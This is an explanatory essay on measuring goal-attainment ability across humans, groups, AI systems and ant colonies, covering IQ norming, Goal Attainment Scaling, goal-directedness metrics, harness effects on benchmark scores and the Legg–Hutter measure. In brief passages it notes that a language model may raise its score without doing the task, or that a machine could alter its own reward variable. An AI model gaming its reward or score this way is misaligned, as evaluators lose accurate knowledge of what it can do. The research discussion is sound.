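# Measuring the ability to attain goals in people, groups, machines and colonies

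## What is being measured, and why an IQ score cannot do it

Goal-attainment ability is how well a solver can bring about the results that count as its goals, over a stated set of tasks and within a stated budget of time, money, energy, members, tools and practice. A solver is whatever an evaluator treats as one unit, whether a person, a group, a machine, a colony of insects or a mixture of these. A task consists of a starting situation, a set of permitted actions and a rule for how good each result is. Psychologists, animal behaviour researchers and computer scientists have worked on measuring this ability, mostly for one kind of solver at a time, but have not agreed on a method that covers every kind.

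An engineer works out why a pump keeps failing, a research team develops a vaccine, a program plans the routes of a delivery fleet, and an ant colony finds a short path to food and shifts its traffic onto it. Each starts from some situation, acts, and ends up nearer to a result or further from it, so it seems we should be able to compare them, but no ordinary test does. IQ tests are for individual people, benchmarks are for software, biologists design their own experiments for insects, and funders judge research teams by what they publish. The results of each method are meaningful only for comparing solvers of the same kind.

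### Cognitive ability and the ability to achieve goals

Part of the trouble is that people use the word "intelligence" for two things. The writer Magnus Vinding, in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, distinguishes individual cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and remembering, from the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. IQ belongs with the cognitive abilities. A moon landing shows how much the two can differ. It took reasoning at every stage, but also rockets, machine tools, launch sites, a great deal of money and a body of engineering knowledge that no single participant had. One person's cognition, however good, would not have produced it. Vinding gives a starker example, a competent head on a body without arms or legs, which could do nothing about an approaching lion.

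He grants that differences in IQ matter and that IQ reveals a good deal about cognitive ability, but he treats cognitive ability as only one part of what lets people achieve things. He suggests that global GDP is a better measure of a randomly selected person's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals than that person's IQ is. World GDP can't be used to rank people, since it is the same for everyone alive in a given year. But his suggestion does point to a danger in measuring goal attainment, since a measure that doesn't account for the solver's resources will mostly pick up wealth.

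The best-known definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals comes from Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. They looked for common features in psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. In all of them, an entity interacts with an external situation in which success matters, which implies a goal. The stress on learning and adaptation also implies that the entity cannot fully anticipate what it will face, so excelling at one fixed, familiar problem is not enough. Legg and Hutter combined these features into an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..." ("Agent" here is the solver, and "environment" is the usual word in formal papers for a task.) They went on to turn this sentence into a formula, but the sentence alone shows that they mean intelligence in Vinding's goal-achieving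 sense. Although the definitions they started from were all about minds, theirs is substrate-neutral, meaning that it makes no reference to what the solver is made of or how it works inside.

An ant colony that does well over a varied set of tasks gets credit for goal-attainment ability, whether its rules were learned or inherited. If it fails as soon as the tasks change, its results will show that too. One can object that this standard is too broad, because ants follow rules that evolution gave them. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes a continuing debate over whether such cases show real intelligence or only complex inherited behaviour. That debate does not affect the measurement of goal-attainment ability, so anyone who feels that "intelligence" is the wrong word can drop it without changing what is measured.

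### How an IQ score comes about

An IQ score shows how a person did on a battery of mental tests relative to people of the same age. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, whose fifth edition (WAIS-5) appeared in August 2024, is a good example because Wechsler's scales have been the most popular IQ tests worldwide for more than half a century (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024, *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*).

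An examiner gives one person a series of short, dissimilar tests. The WAIS-5 has 20 subtests, and seven of them make up the Full Scale IQ: Vocabulary, Similarities, Block Design, Matrix Reasoning, Figure Weights, Digit Sequencing and Coding. The test takes about 45 minutes, according to the publisher's *WAIS-5 “By the numbers”* (Pearson, 2025).

Adding up scores from a vocabulary test and a block puzzle makes sense because people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on the rest. Factor analysis, a technique for replacing many correlated measures with a few underlying ones, yields a single factor, called g, on which all the tests load positively. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, which applies the method to birds, reports that human test batteries usually contain 11 to 17 measures and that g accounts for about half of the variance in people's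 results.

A simplified calculation shows where a share of that size comes from. Suppose there are seven tests and every pair correlates at 0.4. In principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, the first component then accounts for (1 + 6 × 0.4) / 7, or 49%, of the variance. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would account for 1/7, or 14%, the same as any single test. So g describes how results vary together across many people, and it cannot be found from one person's seven results alone because they contain no correlations.

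Real data are messier than seven equal correlations. *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and collective intelligence, notes that the correlation tables behind IQ tests often contain low, zero and even negative values. Psychologists also disagree about what g is. Most treat it as a real attribute that causes people to do well or badly on mental tests in general. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, argue instead that g is a consequence of the correlations, which arise because different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes. On their account, there is no general ability for the factor to measure. An IQ score can be useful to a clinician on either view, but applying g to ants or software looks much less promising if g is a by-product of how human mental processes overlap.

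The last step is norming. A raw total of correct answers becomes an IQ only by comparison with a reference group. In outline:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (result − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's results spread. Someone who scores 60 in an age group with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 gets an IQ of 115. In an older group with a mean of 45 and the same standard deviation, the same score gives an IQ of 122.5. The reference group for the WAIS-5 was 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, with 180 in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each older band, in proportions that closely matched US census data.

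Norms also go out of date. Later generations have tended to answer more items correctly, a drift known as the Flynn effect, so old norms give inflated scores to people who take the test today. In diagnosing intellectual disability, the customary US correction is to subtract 0.3 points for every year since the norms were collected. By that rule, scores from the previous edition, normed in 2007–2008, are about 5 points too high. Winter and colleagues found a drift of only 1.2 points a decade among 186 people who took both editions, which would put the excess closer to 2 points. The size of the correction matters a great deal in American capital cases, where a diagnosis of intellectual disability rules out execution. With either figure, a person can give exactly the same answers and receive a different IQ because the comparison group has changed.

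### Where the steps break down

The obvious obstacle to giving an ant colony an IQ score is the set of tasks in the test. A colony has no vocabulary and cannot copy a pattern with blocks, so the test's format would give it a score of zero however well it forages.

Some programs can take an IQ test and score higher than their abilities warrant. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes a 2003 experiment by Sanghi and Dowe in which a program beat the average human score of 100 on some IQ tests. The program, a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work, had about 960 lines of Perl and a list of 25,143 words. It handled a few common question formats, such as finding the missing number in 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, ? (each term is the sum of the previous two, plus 2, so the answer is 32). On other formats, it got the score of a random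 guess. People who do well on number series tend to be able to do many other things, but this program could only answer those few kinds of question.

The experiment was in effect an early answer to a 2011 challenge from Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, who proposed giving IBM's quiz-winning program Watson a purpose-built test battery and an actual IQ score. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that choosing subtests that programs fail, the natural response to the Perl program, would make the battery work like a CAPTCHA, the distorted-letter puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. It would separate people from the machines of a given year, and somebody would have to replace it whenever the machines improved. Their objection seems right, and it applies to any test whose content depends on what current software does badly.

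The g factor does not solve the problem either, because it is calculated from correlations across a population. Testing machines only on subtests with high g loadings (correlations with g) in humans would not help. This would exclude arithmetic, which has a relatively low loading and which computers are excellent at, but it would keep series completion, which has a very high loading and which simple programs also do well. Item difficulty does not carry over from humans to machines either. Testers work it out from how many people get an item wrong, and a programmer can write software that fails the easy items and passes the hard ones.

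The worst problem is with norming. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the notion of an "average" machine ridiculous, and a simple calculation supports them. If 1,000 people have a mean score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a score of 60 corresponds to an IQ of 115. Adding 1,000 copies of a program that always scores 90 raises the mean to 70 and the standard deviation to about 21. The person who scored 60 then drops to an IQ of 93, even though she has not changed.

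An IQ-style score is more feasible for ant colonies than for programs, because colonies belong to species, which can serve as reference groups. A biologist could give a few dozen colonies of one species the same foraging and nest-moving tasks, look for a common factor and compute norms. The resulting colony IQ might be useful, but it would only rank a colony among others of its species. Putting the colony on one scale with the engineer or the vaccine team would require a shared reference group, and any choice of how many colonies, teams and programs to include would be arbitrary.

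Instruments often come before theory, and a defender of IQ could point out that people built working thermometers without an exact definition of temperature. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo draw this parallel themselves. But if two thermometers of different design agree when placed in the same bath, we have a reason to trust both. Different tests of the Perl program disagree, since it scores above average on an IQ test but would score next to nothing on almost any other task.

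### Five requirements for a replacement

*Measuring Cognitive Abilities of Machines, Humans and Non-Human Animals* (Hernandez-Orallo, Dowe and Hernandez-Lloreda, 2012) proposed universal psychometrics, a discipline for measuring any individual or collective, whether artificial, biological or hybrid. It focuses on cognitive abilities, a narrower subject than goal attainment, but both place much the same demands on the measuring instrument. The failures of IQ outside the populations it was designed for, together with Legg and Hutter's criteria for a general definition, suggest five requirements for such an instrument.

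1. It applies to any solver. The definition cannot depend on a particular set of senses, goals or hardware. A solver that is hopeless at a task should still get a score; Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's example is a flea solving sudokus.

2. It needs no reference population. A solver's number should depend on the task and on what the solver does, and it should stay put when other solvers appear, vanish or multiply. Difficulty then has to come from the task itself.

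3. It gives ordered numbers or better. At a minimum, if A ranks above B and B above C on the stated tasks, A ranks above C. It would be better still if equal gaps meant equal amounts of something. Fifteen IQ points are one standard deviation of a human age group, which is no fixed quantity of ability.

4. It separates ability from resources. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) makes the point for software: with unlimited prior knowledge or training data, experimenters can "buy" any level of skill they like. A rich laboratory with a thousand staff can buy results in the same way.

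5. Someone can carry it out. Legg and Hutter's own measure, taken literally, calls for results over infinitely many tasks, so in practice an evaluator could only approximate it.

IQ testing meets part of this list quite well. A test takes under an hour, ranks people, and holds resources fairly constant by giving everyone the same materials and no helpers. But it can't be applied to every kind of solver, and its scores depend on a reference population. A replacement that fixed those two problems but failed the other requirements would be a poor substitute.

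Some of the requirements also conflict. An evaluator who knows that the subject is an English-speaking adult can pick seven good subtests and finish in a morning, whereas one who knows nothing about the subject has much more to work out first. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo accept this drawback, and they see no reason to replace IQ tests for people. A test can also fail even if its difficulty ratings don't depend on a population. Hernández-Orallo had earlier built the C-test, which rated the difficulty of each number or letter series by the length of the shortest program that generates it. People's results on it correlated strongly with their IQ scores, but the Perl program then did slightly better than the humans had on this test, which contained only one type of task.

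Vinding would object most to separating ability from resources. He regards cognitive abilities as tools like any others, which implies that there is no natural line between a solver and its equipment. He may be right, but an evaluator can still draw a line by stating what counts as part of the solver and counting everything else as a resource, as long as the rule is set before the test and applies to every solver being compared. Vinding also doubts that accomplishment fits on a single axis. His own analogy, GDP, only partly supports this, because GDP leaves a great deal out but is still a single, highly informative number.

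*A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) is another attempt at a fully general account, covering all systems from physics to biology, humans and AI. It divides intelligence into solving the step at hand and planning the sequence of steps, and expresses it either in units of information or relative to the difficulty of the goal.

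## Deciding who the solver is and what its goal is

An evaluator is free to decide what counts as part of the solver, but the decision can change the score a lot. Suppose a mathematician has a week to find a counterexample to a conjecture. On paper she might check a few hundred cases. With a computer she can check billions, so she may succeed where she would otherwise fail. A company that needs counterexamples will want to measure her and the computer together, since she will have the computer when she works there. An examiner who wants to know how well she reasons might measure her alone.

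Whether we find any ability to measure in ants can depend on whether we treat one ant or the whole colony as the solver. Given a long and a short route to food, a colony often settles on the short one, although no ant has compared the two. Ants on the short route get back sooner, so scent builds up faster there and attracts more ants. The colony would therefore show a lot of ability to choose short routes, even though an ant tested alone would show little.

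The best figures on how much it matters where we draw the solver's boundary come from language models. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the solver has to work out by playing. To play, a model needs software called a harness, which shows it each situation, carries out its moves and controls what it remembers from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, for about $26,000, with the organisation's Standard harness, in which the model carries forward the notes it chooses to keep. With a harness that also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. Memory seems to have mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness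 with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed about this in July 2026, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense old context. According to the technology site The Decoder, OpenAI argued that benchmarks always measure a model together with its technical setup, and ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Both arguments are sound, because testing with the provider's settings shows what a customer can get done with the product, while holding the setup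 constant makes it possible to compare models.

A score can mislead when it is reported without the harness that produced it. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the scores came from different harnesses, and TNW acknowledged doing this in its own launch coverage. That is like comparing a mathematician who has a computer with one who doesn't and attributing the whole difference to the mathematicians.

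A report should list the members, tools and memory that belong to the solver, and any outside resources it used. If drawing the solver's boundary differently, but still plausibly, would change the ranking, the evaluator should give the results for both boundaries.

### The tester's goals and the solver's own

The choice of solver also affects what counts as success. A worker ant that dies defending the nest has failed if the solver is the ant and its goal is to survive, but its death may have helped the colony succeed if the colony is the solver.

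The simplest way to set a goal is for the tester to assign one. Every solver is then scored on the same goal, which makes the scores comparable. But the solver may not care about the assigned goal. A rat that has just eaten may ignore the food at the end of a maze, a bored student may leave questions blank, and a language model may find a way to raise its score without doing the task. A low score can therefore mean that the solver wasn't trying to attain the goal.

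Using the solver's own goals avoids this problem but creates another, because the evaluator then has to compare success at different things. *Goal Attainment Scaling* (Kiresuk and Sherman, 1968) gave clinicians a method for doing this, developed to evaluate treatment at a mental health centre in Minneapolis. The centre's patients were 16 to 80 years old, and their education ranged from less than eighth grade to doctoral study. Clinicians objected to the use of a standard personality test, saying "I'm not trying to cure his Multiphasic!" Giving every patient the same questionnaire meant scoring many of them on problems they didn't have.

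In Goal Attainment Scaling, a clinician or committee chooses goals for each patient before treatment and writes a scale of possible outcomes for each goal. The most likely outcome gets 0, the worst outcome thought likely gets −2 and the best anticipated gets +2. For a man who depended heavily on his mother, −2 was living at home and doing nothing without her approval, while 0 included choosing his own friends and activities without checking with her. The outcomes have to be concrete enough for a follow-up worker who took no part in the treatment to judge which one the patient reached, for example a year later. The committee can also weight some goals more heavily than others.

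The ratings then go into a formula for a single score, T:

T = 50 + 10 × Σwx / √((1 − ρ)Σw² + ρ(Σw)²)

Here x is the rating on a goal, w is its weight, Σ means the sum over all the goals, and ρ is the average correlation between ratings on different goals. If the committee has set realistic scales, each rating will average 0 across patients with a standard deviation of about 1, and T will average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation matters because goals that tend to succeed or fail together produce extreme totals more often. Few clinicians could estimate it for each patient, so Kiresuk and Sherman suggested assuming 0.3.

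Suppose a patient has two equally weighted goals and scores +1 on one and 0 on the other. The numerator is 1, and the denominator is √(0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4), or about 1.61. T is then 50 + 10/1.61, which is about 56. A correlation of 0 would have given 57 and a correlation of 1 would have given 55, so the guessed correlation of 0.3 makes little difference here. The weights can matter more. If the first goal has weight 30 and the second has weight 10, the same ratings give a T of about 59. Swapping the ratings lowers T to 53.

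T measures progress against expectation. A runner who expects to finish 10 kilometres in 60 minutes and takes 55 might rate a +1, for a T of 60. Another who expects to take 35 minutes and takes 36 might rate a −1, for a T of 40. The second runner is far faster but has the lower score. People who set their own expectations can also raise their scores by setting them low.

Kiresuk and Sherman recognised the problem of easy goals and had a partial remedy. They meant the scores to compare treatments, and proposed assigning patients to treatments at random after the committee had set the goals, so that easy goals would help every treatment about equally. They advised caution in comparing scores over time or between programmes. The goals in their method are also only loosely the patient's own, since a professional chooses them and may overrule the patient. Having the therapist and patient write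 the scale together brings it closer to the patient's own goals, but *Goal-Attainment Scaling as a Method for Evaluating Mental Health Programs* warns that too much optimism about therapy may make the scores less valid. A measure of ability could still use a solver's own goals, but it would have to judge their difficulty without relying on the solver's expectations.

### Solvers that cannot state a goal

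We can't ask an ant colony what its goal is. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, we are justified in ascribing goals and other mental states to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. If assuming that the colony is trying to bring in food predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do, we may treat that as its goal without first finding a goal inside the colony.

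MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. They work out how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave at every level of competence, from random wandering to perfect pursuit, making its behaviour as random as each level of success allows. They then pick the level that best predicts the real mouse and see how far it improves on a coin flip:

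goal-directedness = average log-probability of the moves under the best goal-based model − average log-probability under random choice

The best model here, like the mouse, heads for the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

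A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the location of the cheese predicts its moves just as well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign in such cases if this seems odd. More importantly, these scores measure the evidence that a system is pursuing a goal, not how much it can achieve. In one of their experiments, an agent had to reach a goal square while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area, perfect play scored lower, because more ways of behaving now did well and success was therefore weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal.

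A system's goal-directedness score depends heavily on which goals the evaluator considers. Any system with fixed responses is maximally goal-directed towards performing its own actions, so that score is uninformative. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring systems on goals about the state of the world instead, but they accept that a system may get a misleadingly low score if the evaluator overlooks the goal it is pursuing. The calculation may also be impractical for anything much larger than a toy problem.

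In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their technical counterexamples, a mouse in a grid without cheese behaves the same whether it is looking for cheese or wandering about. The measure gives zero for a goal that a system cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then the highest score any behaviour could get, so a zero doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal.

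Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can swap the cheese for something else and rule out some of these, but more than one description will always fit everything the mouse has done. I think this rules out claims to have found an ant colony's one true goal. It is less of a problem for measuring attainment, which only requires the evaluator to state a goal precisely and check it against behaviour. "This colony brought in 40 grams of sugar" is true whatever the colony wanted, though whether 40 grams was the best it could do depends on whether it was trying.

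Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other may be reasoning about it too. The calculations soon become unmanageable. If the mice cooperate, an evaluator can sometimes avoid the problem by treating the pair as one solver and scoring what they achieve together, as with an ant colony. Joint scoring doesn't work for competing mice, and it doesn't show what each mouse was trying to do.

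### Inability and not trying

If a solver does badly at a goal it understands, it may lack the ability or it may not be using it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to separate the two for tasks that break down into parts. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, which is closer to effort than MacDermott and colleagues' definition is. They test a model on each part separately, calculate how well it would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully, and compare that with what it actually does:

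goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result)

In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from a set of three to five that are each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so averaging several gives a better estimate. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. They then use the errors from that test to simulate 10,000 choices, which shows how tall the towers would be if the model measured as carefully as it can. Suppose random choices give an average of 15 centimetres, careful ones would give 17 and the model's real towers average 16. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

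The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 on this task and three others, which involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its skills allowed.

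A model's performance was not a reliable guide to its effort. When the models had to build the two towers despite random disturbances, none did so perfectly, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their skills permitted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they did no better than the others on the full task, even though they were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement.

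A model that measures well in isolation and badly in a larger task might be unable to do better, because combining several skills is itself a skill. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right plan, and that the length of the text they had to keep track of did not explain the drop in performance. This makes inability less likely but doesn't exclude it. The models may also have been pursuing another goal, since developers often train them to keep their answers short. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal that balances an experimenter's goal against saving energy.

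A more recent experiment shows how a model can appear to pursue a goal it wasn't assigned. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. We can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it "wanted" the key or had just learned that keys usually matter. Arghal and colleagues therefore also examined the model's internal activity, from which they could recover a rough map of the model's position and the goal's. Such evidence can help an evaluator interpret a failure, but it can't be part of the definition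 of a measure that also has to apply to ant colonies and research teams.

To measure what a solver *can* achieve, evaluators have to try to get its best effort. They should report how they tried, whether with food, pay or a carefully worded prompt. When they have reason to doubt the solver's effort, they should describe a poor result as a lower bound on its ability.

### Measuring prediction instead

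The computer scientist David Gamez, in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), thinks that universal measures of intelligence should not use goals or rewards. He points out that a computer treats a variable called "reward" no differently from one called "punishment". A machine that sets its own goals can choose trivial ones, such as every pattern that a randomly flickering light might produce, and achieve them by doing nothing. It might also raise its reward variable directly. Goal-based measures also confuse intelligence with strength. If two agents make the same good plan for moving a heavy rock 50 metres and only one is strong enough to carry it out, the strong one will score as more intelligent.

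Gamez's alternative is to measure how well a system predicts its own future internal states, such as its sensor readings. He chose internal states because a robot, a dog and a person in the same room sense very different things, and testing a person on predicting smells would be unfair. For each prediction he calculates a match between 0 and 1, based on the Hellinger distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual ones. If a system gives a 70% chance to something that is certain to happen, the match is 1 − √(1 − √0.7), or about 0.60. He adds up the matches over all the situations the system can tell apart and multiplies by a factor for how complex the predictions are, so predicting a very regular world adds little to the score. Another adjustment keeps two nearly identical environments from both counting in full. Gamez has tried this on a simulated agent with four sensors, which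 learned to predict what it would sense after each move in a maze.

Measuring prediction does separate understanding from physical power, but it has similar problems. A system could create many internal counters that go up by one at each step and predict them perfectly. Gamez concedes that this would inflate its score, and suggests giving less weight to states that have little connection to the environment. He also notes that his formula gives some credit for random guessing. A 50–50 guess about something certain gets a match of 0.46, not far below the 0.60 for the better prediction. Above all, somebody has to decide which physical states of a brain or computer count as its internal states and which count as predictions, and it is hard to see how to start doing this for an ant colony.

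Most of his objections to goals apply to solvers that choose their own goals and score their own success. If the evaluator sets the goal beforehand and checks the result in the world, a solver gains nothing by picking an easy goal or changing its own reward variable. Subtracting the result of random behaviour, as Everitt and colleagues do, removes the credit for goals that would be met anyway. The evaluator also does not have to assume that a machine feels anything when it succeeds.

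In the rock example, a goal-based measure does favour the strong agent. If strength is part of the solver, this is the right result for goal-attainment ability, since the strong agent can move the rock and the weak one can't. An evaluator who wants to compare their planning can count only the planner as the solver and give both the same lifting machine. A goal-based measure cannot recover the quality of a plan from a result that depended on strength, so anyone who uses "intelligence" in Gamez's sense will need a separate test for it.

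## Choosing the tasks and deciding how much each counts

Once an evaluator has settled who the solver is and what its goals are, the choice of tasks can still decide who comes out ahead. Suppose solver X scores 0.9 at planning delivery routes and 0.3 at finding faults in pumps, on a scale from 0 to 1, while solver Y scores 0.5 and 0.6. If route planning has a weight of 0.7 and fault-finding 0.3, X wins:

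X = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72

Y = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

Swapping the weights puts Y ahead, 0.57 to 0.48, although neither solver has changed. X is ahead whenever route planning has more than 3/7 (about 43%) of the weight.

Any single score for several tasks depends on weights like these, even if nobody wrote them down. An evaluator who averages ten results gives each a weight of one tenth, so if nine of the tasks are arithmetic, arithmetic has 90% of the weight. The method of combining the results can also change the ranking. With equal weights, X beats Y by 0.60 to 0.55 on the ordinary average. The geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, penalises a weak result more heavily and puts Y ahead, 0.55 to 0.52.

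The weights would not affect the ranking if one solver did at least as well as the other on every task. This will rarely be true of solvers as different as an ant colony and a research team, so it would help to have weights that favour no solver.

### Counting every task equally

If every possible task counts equally, every solver gets the same score. Suppose a solver must press one of two buttons, and each button scores either 0 or 1. There are four possible tasks of this kind. The left button scores 1 in two of them, and so does the right, so the solver averages 0.5 whichever button it presses.

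Learning doesn't help either. Adding a second round with two new buttons makes 16 possible tasks. A solver that presses the left button in round one and gets a reward has narrowed these down to eight. In round two, each new button gives a reward in four of those eight, so what the solver has learned doesn't help it choose between them.

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the general result for optimisation methods, known as the "no free lunch" theorem, in 1997. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a version for solvers that act and receive rewards. His tasks have a finite number of states and never return to an earlier one. For any action in any state, each task that gives one reward for that action is matched by another task that gives a different reward but is otherwise identical. The solver can't tell the two apart until it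 has acted, so every solver gets the same average reward over the whole set. Hibbard defends the restriction on repeated states by arguing that the physical universe satisfies it, because some irreversible process is always going on somewhere.

In a set like this, past experience doesn't help predict what comes next, so a useful weighting has to favour tasks where it does. Equal weights can still make sense for a short list of chosen tasks, but only because the evaluator already favoured such tasks when drawing up the list.

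### Counting simple tasks most

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their informal definition into a formula that includes every computable task but gives simple ones more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−L(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable tasks μ

Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the score of a policy π, the rule the solver uses to pick its next action based on everything that has happened so far. The formula doesn't depend on how the solver arrives at its actions, so π can describe a program or a person pressing keys.

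A task μ returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good solver will notice after some rounds and change its guess. Legg and Hutter include only computable tasks, which are those a program could run, including any chance events. They leave out all other tasks because some have no finite description and most have no structure that a solver could learn.

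V(π, μ) is the expected total reward for policy π in task μ. The measure includes only tasks in which the total reward can never exceed 1. It therefore needs no separate rule for how much a reward now is worth compared with one later, because each task's schedule of rewards determines that.

L(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the task. A short program can print a string of a trillion zeros, but a random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself, so L(μ) has little to do with the task's size. The weight 2^(−L(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so a task with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

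A toy example with three tasks of 2, 3 and 5 bits, weighted 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32, shows the effect. A specialist that gets 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0 on them scores 0.025 + 0.0125 + 0.031, or about 0.07. A generalist that gets 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 scores 0.2 + 0.075 + 0.003, or about 0.28. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Chess takes a fairly long program to specify, so it has little weight, and Deep Blue could do nothing else. They rank it below a program that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation and repeats that action 90% of the time.

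Tasks with long descriptions get little weight partly because there are infinitely many tasks, and their weights can have a finite sum only if they shrink towards zero as the descriptions get longer. Legg and Hutter also appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but a test-taker who answered 58 would get no credit. Weighting tasks by simplicity rewards solvers, on average, for expecting simple patterns.

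"On average" matters, as another of their examples shows. A stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Each yes wins the note, except that a yes to the 13th gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no to the 13th and live. Saying yes is still the most intelligent choice given what the player knows. It also scores higher under the formula, which gives more weight to games with shorter descriptions, because a game in which yes always wins has a shorter description than one with an exception in round 13.

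Hibbard doubts that Occam's razor applies, because it is a rule for choosing between answers and the programs in this formula are questions. Longer programs pose harder questions, so they should arguably count for more. He also points out that a lucky move early in a simple task can add more to the score than good play in a very hard one. Legg and Hutter accept that complexity and difficulty are different, since a complex task is very easy if it gives the full reward whatever the solver does. They weight by complexity anyway, because the razor applies to the solver's model of its whole situation, including the parts that don't affect its reward.

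Nobody can calculate a solver's exact score. There are infinitely many tasks, and there is also no general method for finding L(μ). To be sure that a description is the shortest, we would have to know what every shorter program does, and we can't always tell whether a running program will ever stop. AIXI, the theoretical solver with the highest possible score, has the same problem. It considers every computable task that fits its experience so far, weights each by simplicity and takes the action with the highest expected reward, which no real computer could do. Legg and Hutter didn't know how people would score, but they thought that humans, whose brains are specialised for human senses, might not do much better than some learning algorithms.

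### The language that describes the tasks

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In theory papers, the language comes from a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching to another machine changes L(μ) by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two. Because L(μ) is an exponent in the formula for a task's weight, a 10-bit translator can change that weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this could change the ranking of solvers, but they expected the effect to be small for very able solvers, as long as the machine was simple.

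Hibbard showed that the choice of machine can make a solver's score depend almost entirely on one arbitrary task. He picks any task and designs a machine on which the one-symbol program "1" specifies it. That task then has a description length of one bit and a weight of 1/2. Every program for another task has to begin with a long row of zeros, and if the row is long enough, all the other tasks together weigh less than 1/1,000. A solver's score is then almost exactly half its result on the chosen task.

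He then uses this to show how a rival can outscore AIXI. A table of AIXI's possible moves over its first steps is enough to define a task that gives no reward for those moves and full reward for the rival's. The rival can score higher overall if the machine gives this task half the weight and most of the reward comes during those steps. This is consistent with AIXI's optimality, which holds only on the machine that supplied its weights.

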